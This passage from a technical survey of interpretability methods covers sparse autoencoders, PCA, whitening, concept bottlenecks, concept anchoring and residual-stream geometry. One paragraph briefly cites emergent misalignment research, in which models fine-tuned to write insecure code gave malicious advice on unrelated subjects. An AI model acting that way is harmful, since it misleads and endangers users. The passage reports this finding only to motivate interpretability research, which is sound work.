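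SAEs also reconstruct activations better than PCA does with the same number of coefficients. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with 64 active units on several language models. The SAEs had a smaller error than both the first 64 principal components and an adaptive PCA baseline that also used 64 components.

But accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. K-means clustering replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of centres, which amounts to sparse coding with a single active unit whose value is always 1. In an informal test on Pythia-70M with thousands of centres, it explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs. In a similar test on GPT-2, it explained 87%, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active units. Neither test was peer reviewed, but they suggest that a large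 enough dictionary can approximate most activations whether or not the model builds them from sparse features.

### PCA's properties inside sparse autoencoders

Several researchers have tried to improve SAEs by giving them properties of PCA. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whiten the activations before encoding them. They apply the sparsity penalty in the whitened space, then undo the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error.

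Whitening removes the differences in variance that PCA uses to tell its axes apart, but an SAE can still use sparsity to find directions. Whitening can even make this easier. For example, the two causes acting along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become perpendicular after whitening. In a two-dimensional simulation, Sarawatula and Klindt found that the sparsest code missed the true directions before whitening and matched them afterwards.

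They then trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and averaged the results over both models and several settings. "Single-unit probing" is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most relevant unit. "Spurious correlation removal" measures whether switching off a few units can remove an unwanted correlation, for example a profession classifier's reliance on gender. "Targeted probe perturbation" measures whether switching off the units for one class leaves the probes for other classes intact.

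| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Single-unit probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing for both types of SAE. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain in targeted probe perturbation for ReLU SAEs, but from a very low starting point, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored lower than unwhitened TopK SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the changes in the last two measures were not statistically significant. Reconstruction became slightly worse for both types, possibly because whitening gives directions that contain mostly noise the same weight as all the others.

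Matryoshka SAEs use a nested code, as nested dropout does. The first units have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on. This is meant to prevent feature absorption, a side effect of rewarding sparsity.

Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" along two perpendicular directions of length 1. A text about a pig activates both, so separate units for the two features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single unit pointing along their sum adds only √2 ≈ 1.41. The SAE therefore learns a "pig" unit that also encodes "mammal", and the "mammal" unit does not activate on pigs. A reader who labels the latter unit "mammal" will be right about all but an arbitrary few animals. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group is too small to have a unit for every animal, so its "mammal" unit has to activate on pigs as well.

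Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of eight measures when between 40 and 200 units were active, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 units to 65,000 worsened absorption in every type, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs did not show the same advantage in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts less clearly. Their ordering is also looser than PCA's because it ranks groups of units rather than individual units.

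Orthogonality is harder to borrow, because a dictionary larger than the space cannot be orthogonal. OrtSAE, introduced in 2025, penalises pairs of dictionary vectors with a high cosine. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a similar penalty, the sum of squared inner products between the columns of the decoder. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the sum over all pairs is never smaller than

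(n²/d − n)/2

and it reaches this minimum exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. For three vectors in a plane the minimum is 0.75, which the triangle achieves. For a dictionary of 73,728 vectors in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the minimum corresponds to a typical cosine of only 0.02. Near-orthogonality is therefore compatible with a great deal of superposition.

Such a penalty risks spreading the dictionary's directions evenly even if the model's features are not evenly spread. The directions for "cat" and "dog" may be close together because the model treats the two animals alike, and pushing them apart would misrepresent the model. *MetaSAEs* (2026) makes the related criticism that OrtSAE treats all pairs of features the same way. MetaSAEs instead penalises features that a few other directions can reconstruct, because this suggests that the features are mixtures.

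Two other methods restrict orthogonality to where it seems justified. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on Park and colleagues' work on causally separable concepts and makes the encoder direction of each top-level feature orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. The researchers report that this greatly reduced the number of features that were never active. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder, which is orthogonal to the feature just selected. Matching pursuit can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested it on artificial data with known features and found that it improved its reconstructions by exploiting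 the noise that superposition creates.

### When one component dominates

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component can distort how researchers train and evaluate SAEs. Language models produce a few extremely large activation values, which often depend little on the text and attract the model's attention to particular tokens. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first component.

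An SAE can therefore explain almost all the variance while reconstructing everything outside the first component badly. If the first component accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

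The dominant component also makes important features unstable. If it lies along (1, 0), a TopK SAE can reproduce it with one unit pointing the same way, or with two units along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), whose vertical parts cancel. Other mirror-image pairs work too, so SAEs with different random starting weights learn different pairs. Switching off one unit of a pair leaves the other's vertical part uncancelled. This disrupts the model, so both units appear very important.

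To measure stability, Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if another training run had a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

One remedy was to add the ‖z‖₁ penalty to a TopK SAE. In the example, two units at 60 degrees to the component need coefficients that add up to 2, while a single aligned unit needs only 1, so the penalty favors the aligned unit. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of matched features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no effect on reconstruction. The other remedy was to subtract the first principal component before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. PCA works well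 here because the first eigenvalue is much larger than the others, which makes the first component's direction very stable.

Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary stable. With the first component removed, 44% to 68% of all features had a match in another run. Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only 30% for SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features often fail to recur even though the subspaces they span largely recur. A plain linear autoencoder has much the same problem, since it reliably finds the right subspace but not the axes within it.

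### Random dictionaries

Two runs can give matching but incorrect descriptions of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who also developed OrtSAE, therefore began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data whose features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of units and sparsity.

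When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in language, each of the four methods explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

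On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One had a decoder fixed at random directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-2B. To test causal editing, they replaced, for example, values in the code for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still associating it with French.

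| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single-unit probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that high scores do not establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal, so it is less random than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. By comparison, in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given feature among 73,728 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.1.

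Versions with fully random parts did worse on most measures. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and at most settings they scored 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the units had an interpretability score above 0.7. The version with a random decoder matched the fully trained SAE in single-unit probing at one sparsity setting, with an accuracy of 0.70. But its encoder was trained and could learn when each unit should be active, which is all this test measures.

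Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say explicitly that their results are not a verdict against SAEs themselves. A different control supports that distinction. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, and those SAEs scored significantly lower on most measures than SAEs on the trained model. SAE scores therefore reflect something the model has learned, though they cannot confirm that each unit is one of the model's features.

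### Understanding a feature and using it

A feature can also be easy to describe but have little effect on the model. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model was writing, and another language model rated whether the text expressed the feature's concept, followed the instructions and remained fluent.

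Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active units. With 500 or more active units, the estimates were slightly negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

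Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best existing selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. One likely reason is that the interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, whereas steering uses the feature's direction in the decoder. Similarly, the direction a linear probe uses to detect a property may not be the direction that changes it.

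Researchers dispute whether SAEs are poor tools for steering. *AxBench* (2025) reported that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributes this result largely to the labels attached to the SAE features. It found that with labels chosen by a different method, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, an *AxBench* baseline that fine-tunes a small number of additional weights. The paper still concludes that SAEs are not the cure-all some researchers had hoped for.

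### Features on circles and curves

Both PCA and SAEs describe an activation as a sum of directions, but some features do not correspond to a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

If the seven days are equally common and sit at equal angles around a unit circle, their covariance matrix is ½·I, so PCA can find the plane but not a unique pair of axes within it, just as with the triangle. Choosing an axis by hand does not help much. On an axis that points toward Monday, Monday scores 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Moving two days later is a rotation of about 103 degrees. Adding a fixed vector cannot replace this rotation, because the step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Sunday.

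An SAE could learn one unit for each day of the week. A reader could name all seven units correctly without learning that the model represents the days as a cycle. The cycle shows up in the angles between the units, since neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and more distant days have lower cosines.

No number of SAE units is the correct one for a quantity that varies continuously around a circle. If an SAE covers the circle with n equally spaced units and uses one at a time, its largest squared error is sin²(π/n), which is 0.19 for 7 units and 0.002 for 70. A larger SAE therefore divides the circle more finely, so the number of features depends on the size of the SAE as well as on the model.

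*The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found in a real language model. Words are arranged along the curve by how they sound, from perfect rhymes for "-ore" such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor ones such as "wire". An SAE had split this curve into 23 features. The features' automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", legal labels such as "Petitioner", and descriptions of right triangles. Several labels fit the words near one point on the curve, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire says researchers can reconstruct such curves from SAE features, and it still considers SAEs valuable for breaking down a model's activations at scale.

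Curvature also affects steering. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley, and found that the network represented the car's positions as points on a curve. Moving an activation along the curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump. Such a line can pass far from the curve. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day.

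Some of these quantities also change in a regular way as the text continues. Goodfire cites work showing that the number of characters in a line of text is represented by a position on a smooth curve, which advances with every word. The standard SAE loss treats each activation separately, so it has no term for how activations change from one word to the next. PCA also ignores sequence, and would return the same components if the same activations came in a different order.

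## Fixing the meaning of an axis with labels

Researchers who train an SAE learn what its units represent only after training, and another run may produce different units. With labelled examples, they can instead choose a concept first and then align one axis with it. If the code is already white, a few labels may be enough, because whitening fixes everything except the rotation.

For the two causes acting along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), PCA followed by whitening gives the coordinates (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Suppose we collect examples in which the first cause is strong, with s₁ = 2 and s₂ varying around zero as usual. Their average code is about (1.41, 1.41). If we rotate the axes so that the first points at this average, the first coordinate becomes s₁. The second axis stays perpendicular to the first, so the second coordinate becomes s₂, up to its sign. This works even for Gaussian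 causes, which varimax cannot separate.

The number of labels needed depends on the number of coordinates in the code. The axis is typically about 9 degrees off with 10 examples and about 3 degrees off with 100, because s₂ does not average exactly zero over a small sample. A whitened code with 512 coordinates has 511 such errors, which together would put an axis estimated from 100 examples almost 50 degrees off.

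### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, build this rotation into image classifiers. Their module replaces one normalisation layer of a trained network and transforms each code z in two steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by a whitening matrix W, for which WᵀW is the inverse of the code's covariance matrix.
2. Rotate the result so that examples of each concept score as high as possible on that concept's axis.

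The new axes q₁, q₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀW(z − μ) over the examples of concept j)

The network learns its ordinary classification task with the rotation fixed. Every 20 batches, training switches to a set of concept examples and updates only the rotation. The concept labels therefore determine the axes but do not directly train the features.

Chen and colleagues tested the module on four networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Their concepts were objects such as "airplane" and "bed", with examples cropped from a separate dataset. After one more pass through the training data, each network's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the original's, and two of the four improved slightly.

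They measured the purity of an axis as the probability that an image of its concept scores higher on that axis than an image of some other object. Random scores would give a purity of 0.5. The table shows the results for one network, with the module in an early or a late layer.

| Concept | 2nd layer | 16th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bed | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Person | 0.76 | 0.97 |

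In the second layer, the images that score highest on the "airplane" axis show white or grey objects against a blue background. The layer cannot yet represent aeroplanes, so the rotation aligns the axis with the closest feature the layer does represent. A reader who trusts the label would misread this axis, even though the training worked as intended.

The module also separated the concepts. In the original network, the average cosine between codes of different concepts was 0.94 times the average between codes of the same concept, and the module reduced this ratio to 0.35. Adding a loss that classified the concepts, without whitening, reduced it only to 0.85. Rotating all the codes together does not change the cosines between them, so this improvement comes from the whitening rather than from the labelled axes.

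A pure axis may still have no influence on the network's decisions. To test this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on one axis among the images and measured how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "airplane" axis raised the loss far more for airfields than for bedrooms. In a network that classified skin lesions, however, one of the two labelled axes ("age under 20") had almost no influence, and the most influential of the layer's 512 axes had no label. To interpret that axis, the researchers had to look at the images that activated it most, which suggested that it responds to the border of the lesion.

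Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky", are harder to place on separate axes. Suppose the average codes of these two concepts have length 1 and are still 60 degrees apart after whitening. The best pair of perpendicular axes misses each average by 15 degrees, so a typical sky image scores 0.26 on the "airplane" axis. More labels would not reduce that score. They suggest letting the axes within a general topic correlate while keeping different topics uncorrelated.

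### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, label every axis, whereas concept whitening leaves most axes unlabeled. The network first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. If the network predicts a concept incorrectly, a person can overwrite the value and see how the answer changes. In the original version, every training example needs a label for every concept.

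A labelled coordinate can still carry information beyond its label, which researchers call leakage. Suppose four equally common bird species differ in two independent ways: whether the wings are yellow and whether the beak is long. Only the wings have labels. The network could output these values for "yellow wings":

| | Long beak | Short beak |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow wings | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Other wings | 0.02 | 0.01 |

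Every value is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. The average concept loss is 0.015, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Yet the four values identify all four species, so a flexible final layer can classify every bird correctly. Someone would read 0.98 as slight doubt about the wings, but it means a short beak. Anyone who overwrites the value with 1 gives the final layer a number that never occurred in training.

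One remedy is to round the concepts before the final layer uses them. In the example, rounding blocks the leak but lowers accuracy to 50%, because the rounded concepts don't distinguish long beaks from short ones. Another remedy is to train the concept predictions on their labels first, then freeze them. Training then doesn't reward the network for encoding beak length in the decimals, though some leakage could still occur by accident. If long beaks tend to obscure the wings, for instance, the network's wing predictions will be less confident for long-beaked birds.

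Designers can also label the beak or give the missing information its own unlabelled coordinates. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), many choose the second option because the labelled concepts rarely contain everything the task requires. The extra coordinates restore accuracy and make leakage less likely, but they also allow the network to reach its answer without using the labelled concepts.

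### Anchoring a single colour

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) reserve a place in the code for one chosen concept and leave the rest mostly free. They tested this on small autoencoders that reproduce colours, given as red, green and blue values, through a bottleneck of four or five coordinates.

The method shapes the code in three ways:

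- **Normalising:** the network divides each code by its length, so all codes lie on a sphere and only their directions matter. This uses up one dimension, which is why colours made of three numbers need at least four coordinates.
- **Separating:** a loss term averages the 100th power of the cosine between pairs of codes. A cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 only 0.00003, so the term affects only pairs that nearly coincide (or point in nearly opposite directions).
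- **Anchoring:** for examples labelled "red", another term equals 1 minus the cosine between the code and a fixed direction, here the first axis.

The labels were sparse and deliberately unreliable. Pure red received its label only 8% of the times it appeared, and an orange halfway to yellow would receive it 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label. This percentage makes the supervision look sparser than it was, because the examples were repeated draws from only 512 colours, each appearing about 190 times. By the labelling formula, roughly 30 colours, or 6% of the palette, would have received the label at least once.

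Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of a code that points toward the red anchor, and it can be switched off. Deletion permanently sets all weights into and out of the red coordinate to zero. The table shows how much each method increased the mean squared error, which was 0.00 for every colour beforehand.

| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: deletion | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: deletion |
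|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppressing red leaves the decoder with almost no information about the colour. If it output middle grey, the error would be 0.25. But the normalising step comes after the deletion and stretches whatever remains of the code to full length in a more or less arbitrary direction. A random colour would give an average error of 0.33.

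In the first design, deletion also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because cyan's code lay at the negative end of the same coordinate. The "isolated" design adds terms that push every example away from the red coordinate and from the direction opposite red. These terms are strong early in training, and the anchor later pulls red back into the empty space. With this design, deletion affected only red.

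The table shows the most selective network that Fraser and Wielopolski found in 60 runs of each design. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error after the intervention (R²). Suppression was reliable, at 0.95 ± 0.02 across runs, but deletion varied much more, at 0.86 ± 0.15. They found no fixed weights for the loss terms that worked, so they adjusted the weights by hand over the course of training, after watching how the codes moved.

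The method can also reserve a plane for a feature. In another network, Fraser and Wielopolski confined strong colours to the first two coordinates, where the hues formed a colour wheel. Deleting both coordinates raised the error for red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.16 to 0.33 but did not affect black, grey or white. Labels can therefore place a circular feature, such as the days of the week, in a known plane without naming either axis.

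### From colours to transformers

Fraser and Wielopolski argue for applying this to language models during training, because networks become harder to reshape after an early period. They also expect related concepts to gather around an anchor, and the concepts that matter for safety to be a small part of a model's concepts. They propose to label whole passages by their source or with an automatic classifier, then weakly pull every token in a labelled passage toward the anchor. They would first test this on a model the size of GPT-2.

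An earlier post on the project, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, cites work on emergent misalignment as evidence that related concepts cluster. In that work, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If even abstract concepts cluster like this, a well-placed anchor might affect a whole family of behaviours.

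The post also lists serious objections. Colours already have a simple geometry that language may lack. Forcing concepts into chosen places could make a large model less capable. "Deception" is also much harder to label than "red". Fraser and Wielopolski add that a deleted concept may leave traces that an attacker could use to recover it.

The transformer architecture is a further obstacle. In the colour network, all information from input to output has to pass through the code. A transformer has many layers and passes information between tokens, so later layers might reconstruct a concept removed from one layer. A language model may also need more labels, since about 80 were enough for a code with four or five coordinates, but its activations have thousands of coordinates.

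### Language models with a concept layer

Sun and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks to language models in 2025 with CB-LLM. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, is the largest publicly available model of this kind, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs uses a language model to name concepts and a classifier to assign them to 11 billion short passages. The concepts cover subject matter, tone, demographics and alignment. In a blind test, people rated how well different names fitted a list of words typical of a concept. The model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names of similar concepts scored 2.72. These ratings are evidence that the names fit the concepts, but not that the classifier assigned them to the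 right passages.

Each label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. During training, the model gives every token t a probability kₜ for the concept, and the loss compares the label with

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

One token with a high probability is enough to satisfy the label, but so are 150 tokens with a probability of 2% each, which combine to 95%. The label therefore does not determine which words the concept refers to.

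The concept layer comes after the last layer of the transformer and splits its activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, û is the same for a much larger number of unlabelled ones, and ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û. Because the output layer is linear, each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. Guide Labs presents this exactness as the basis for faithful explanations, but the sum would be just as exact with random concept vectors, because ε absorbs any difference.

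The remainder ε restores a direct path from activation to output, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes that path as removed. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* likewise classifies Steerling-8B as a residual model. Training randomly drops parts of ε to discourage the model from relying on it, but how much a prediction depends on the labelled concepts still has to be measured.

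A single percentage can also mislead. Suppose the labelled concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones add 5 and the remainder subtracts 2. The concepts then contribute 8 points to a total score of 6, or 133%, and 5 of those 8 points come from concepts without names. Guide Labs reports in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that it named some of the unlabelled concepts after training, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. Researchers face the same task with an SAE.

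A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects to any training on the concept labels, because the model might learn to look interpretable while its concepts have no effect on its decisions. This cannot be true at the output, because every active concept contributes to the token scores. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which may determine the token in ways that the concept layer only describes.

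It is also unclear how much the concept layer reduces performance. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. But those models differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the layer's effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing the same model trained with and without the layer, as Chen and colleagues compared their image classifiers with and without whitening.

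Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested whether changing the labelled concepts can correct the model's mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients, including 132 urgent cases written by a physician. The model identified 47 of the urgent cases as urgent and missed 85. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed emergencies, and overwrote those activations.

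| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Recognised cases lost | Total recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Chosen concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Chosen concepts set to high values typical of recognised cases | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Every intervention lost more cases than it corrected, and the chosen concepts did no better than random ones. The test covers only one task, and the researchers classified the model's answers by keywords. They also describe all 33,732 labelled concepts as medical, although Guide Labs' library is much broader, so most of the concepts may not have suited the task.

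Basu and colleagues had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model without a concept layer. They computed the average difference between its activations for emergencies it recognised and those it missed, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it answered. With the largest multiple, the model recognised 19 of the 79 emergencies it had previously missed and missed only 4 of the 65 it had previously recognised.

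## Structural constraints without labels inside large models

Labels can fix the meaning of an axis only for concepts that someone has thought to label. A structure prior that needs no labels could cover the rest, but most methods for imposing one assume that all the information passes through a narrow code, which large language models don't have.

### A running sum in place of a bottleneck

A transformer keeps a vector for every token of the text, and the vector has the same number of coordinates from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, each block of the model contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. All of them read the stream and add their output to it. After any number of blocks, the stream is

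h = starting vector + sum of all updates so far

A model with 24 blocks of 16 heads each therefore adds 24 × 17 = 408 updates to the starting vector. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such vectors at every layer, and later layers can use all of them.

A designer could still impose a PCA-like form on one layer, but the next block would disturb it. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated after one block, with variances 4 and 1. If the next block adds an independent update with variance 6 along the diagonal between them, the covariance matrix becomes [[7, 3], [3, 4]], and the first principal component turns by about 32 degrees. The residual stream also holds more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features could not all have perpendicular axes.

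Variance is a poor guide to importance here, as it was in nonlinear autoencoders. Each block rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so doubling every value at a position doesn't change the block's input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that a single coordinate can grow very large without changing the next block's computation much.

### Outlier coordinates

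Some coordinates grow very large. *BERT Busters* (2021) found a few in six models of the BERT family. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but significantly disrupted the models. Four other models, including GPT-2, also had such coordinates, but disabling them had varying effects. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked these large coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to how often each token occurs in the training text. A leading component that follows such a coordinate may therefore reflect word frequency more than meaning.

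Estimates of how much variance the outliers carry differ widely. Delisle and Tan found most of the variance along a single component in their models' middle layers. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single coordinate accounts for about 9% on average and the top five for 19%. The two analyses cover different models, and a component can combine several coordinates. The choice of tokens can also change the share greatly. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates with variance 1, except that one of them jumps to 1,000 on one token in a hundred, such as the first token of each passage. That coordinate's variance is then about 9,900, or 71% of the total. Without those tokens, its share falls to 0.02%.

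Fine-tuning can also change the number of outlier coordinates. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), the number rose from 2 to 62 in BERT and fell from 35 to 27 in Pythia-160M.

### Do language models prefer their own axes?

If we rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model's output stays the same. This holds provided the rescaling step only divides each vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) therefore describes the stream as having no rotational preference before training. If that were still true after training, a single coordinate would be no more meaningful than a random direction.

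De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared each model's coordinates with the coordinates of another model, brain activity in people reading the same sentences, and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each of these targets, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on new examples. They repeated this after randomly rotating the activations. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so any drop in correlation must come from the change of axes. Finally, they used gradient descent to search for the rotation that gave the highest correlation.

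The original axes did slightly better than random ones. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. For the linguistic features, their advantage was also small compared with that of the best rotation.

| Feature | Advantage of original over random axes | Score with the best rotation |
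|---|---|---|
| Correct word endings | 0.038 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 0.60 |

The brain data came from two experiments with 627 sentences in total. In the most reliable parts of the brain's language network, random rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These correlations are low partly because brain scans are noisy. Even in those parts, responses to the same sentences in different sessions correlated at only 0.09 and 0.13. Across the whole language network, the original axes scored about a third of the way from the random score to the best one.

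De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". The result held up in most of their checks, at every depth of the models, but in one of the two brain experiments the advantage became marginal when they required matched coordinates to have a positive correlation. They also had to leave out the first token and any final punctuation mark, because the huge activations there inflated the results.

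Gradient descent found the best rotation by using the targets as labels, much as concept whitening does. A single rotation worked almost as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. But those tasks involve only 23 variables, and even the smallest of the 12 models has 768 coordinates, so a rotation that gives each variable its own axis leaves hundreds of axes without a tested meaning. The best rotation is therefore not evidence that a whole model could become readable.

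The original axes help interpretation in another way. When de Varda and colleagues trained linear probes for the linguistic features, a few coordinates in every model carried more of the probe's weight on these axes than after random rotations. This does not mean that each of these coordinates represents a single feature, since a coordinate can respond to several things and still carry more weight than a random direction.

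### Why training might favour an axis

The preference seems to be mostly learned. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. Most of the increase came after the first 60 billion tokens.

Inside a feed-forward network, the axes matter because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two features have the values 1 and −1. If each has its own axis, the activation is (1, −1), and ReLU turns it into (1, 0), which removes only the negative feature. If the features lie along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the activation is (0, 1.41), and ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the diagonal case, whether ReLU cuts off one feature depends on the value of the other.

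The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, but the optimiser's updates can still depend on the choice of axes. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, adapts the step size for each weight, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore produces a step of length 1 in suitable units, while a gradient of (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, produces a step of (1, 1), with length 1.41. Plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length in both cases.

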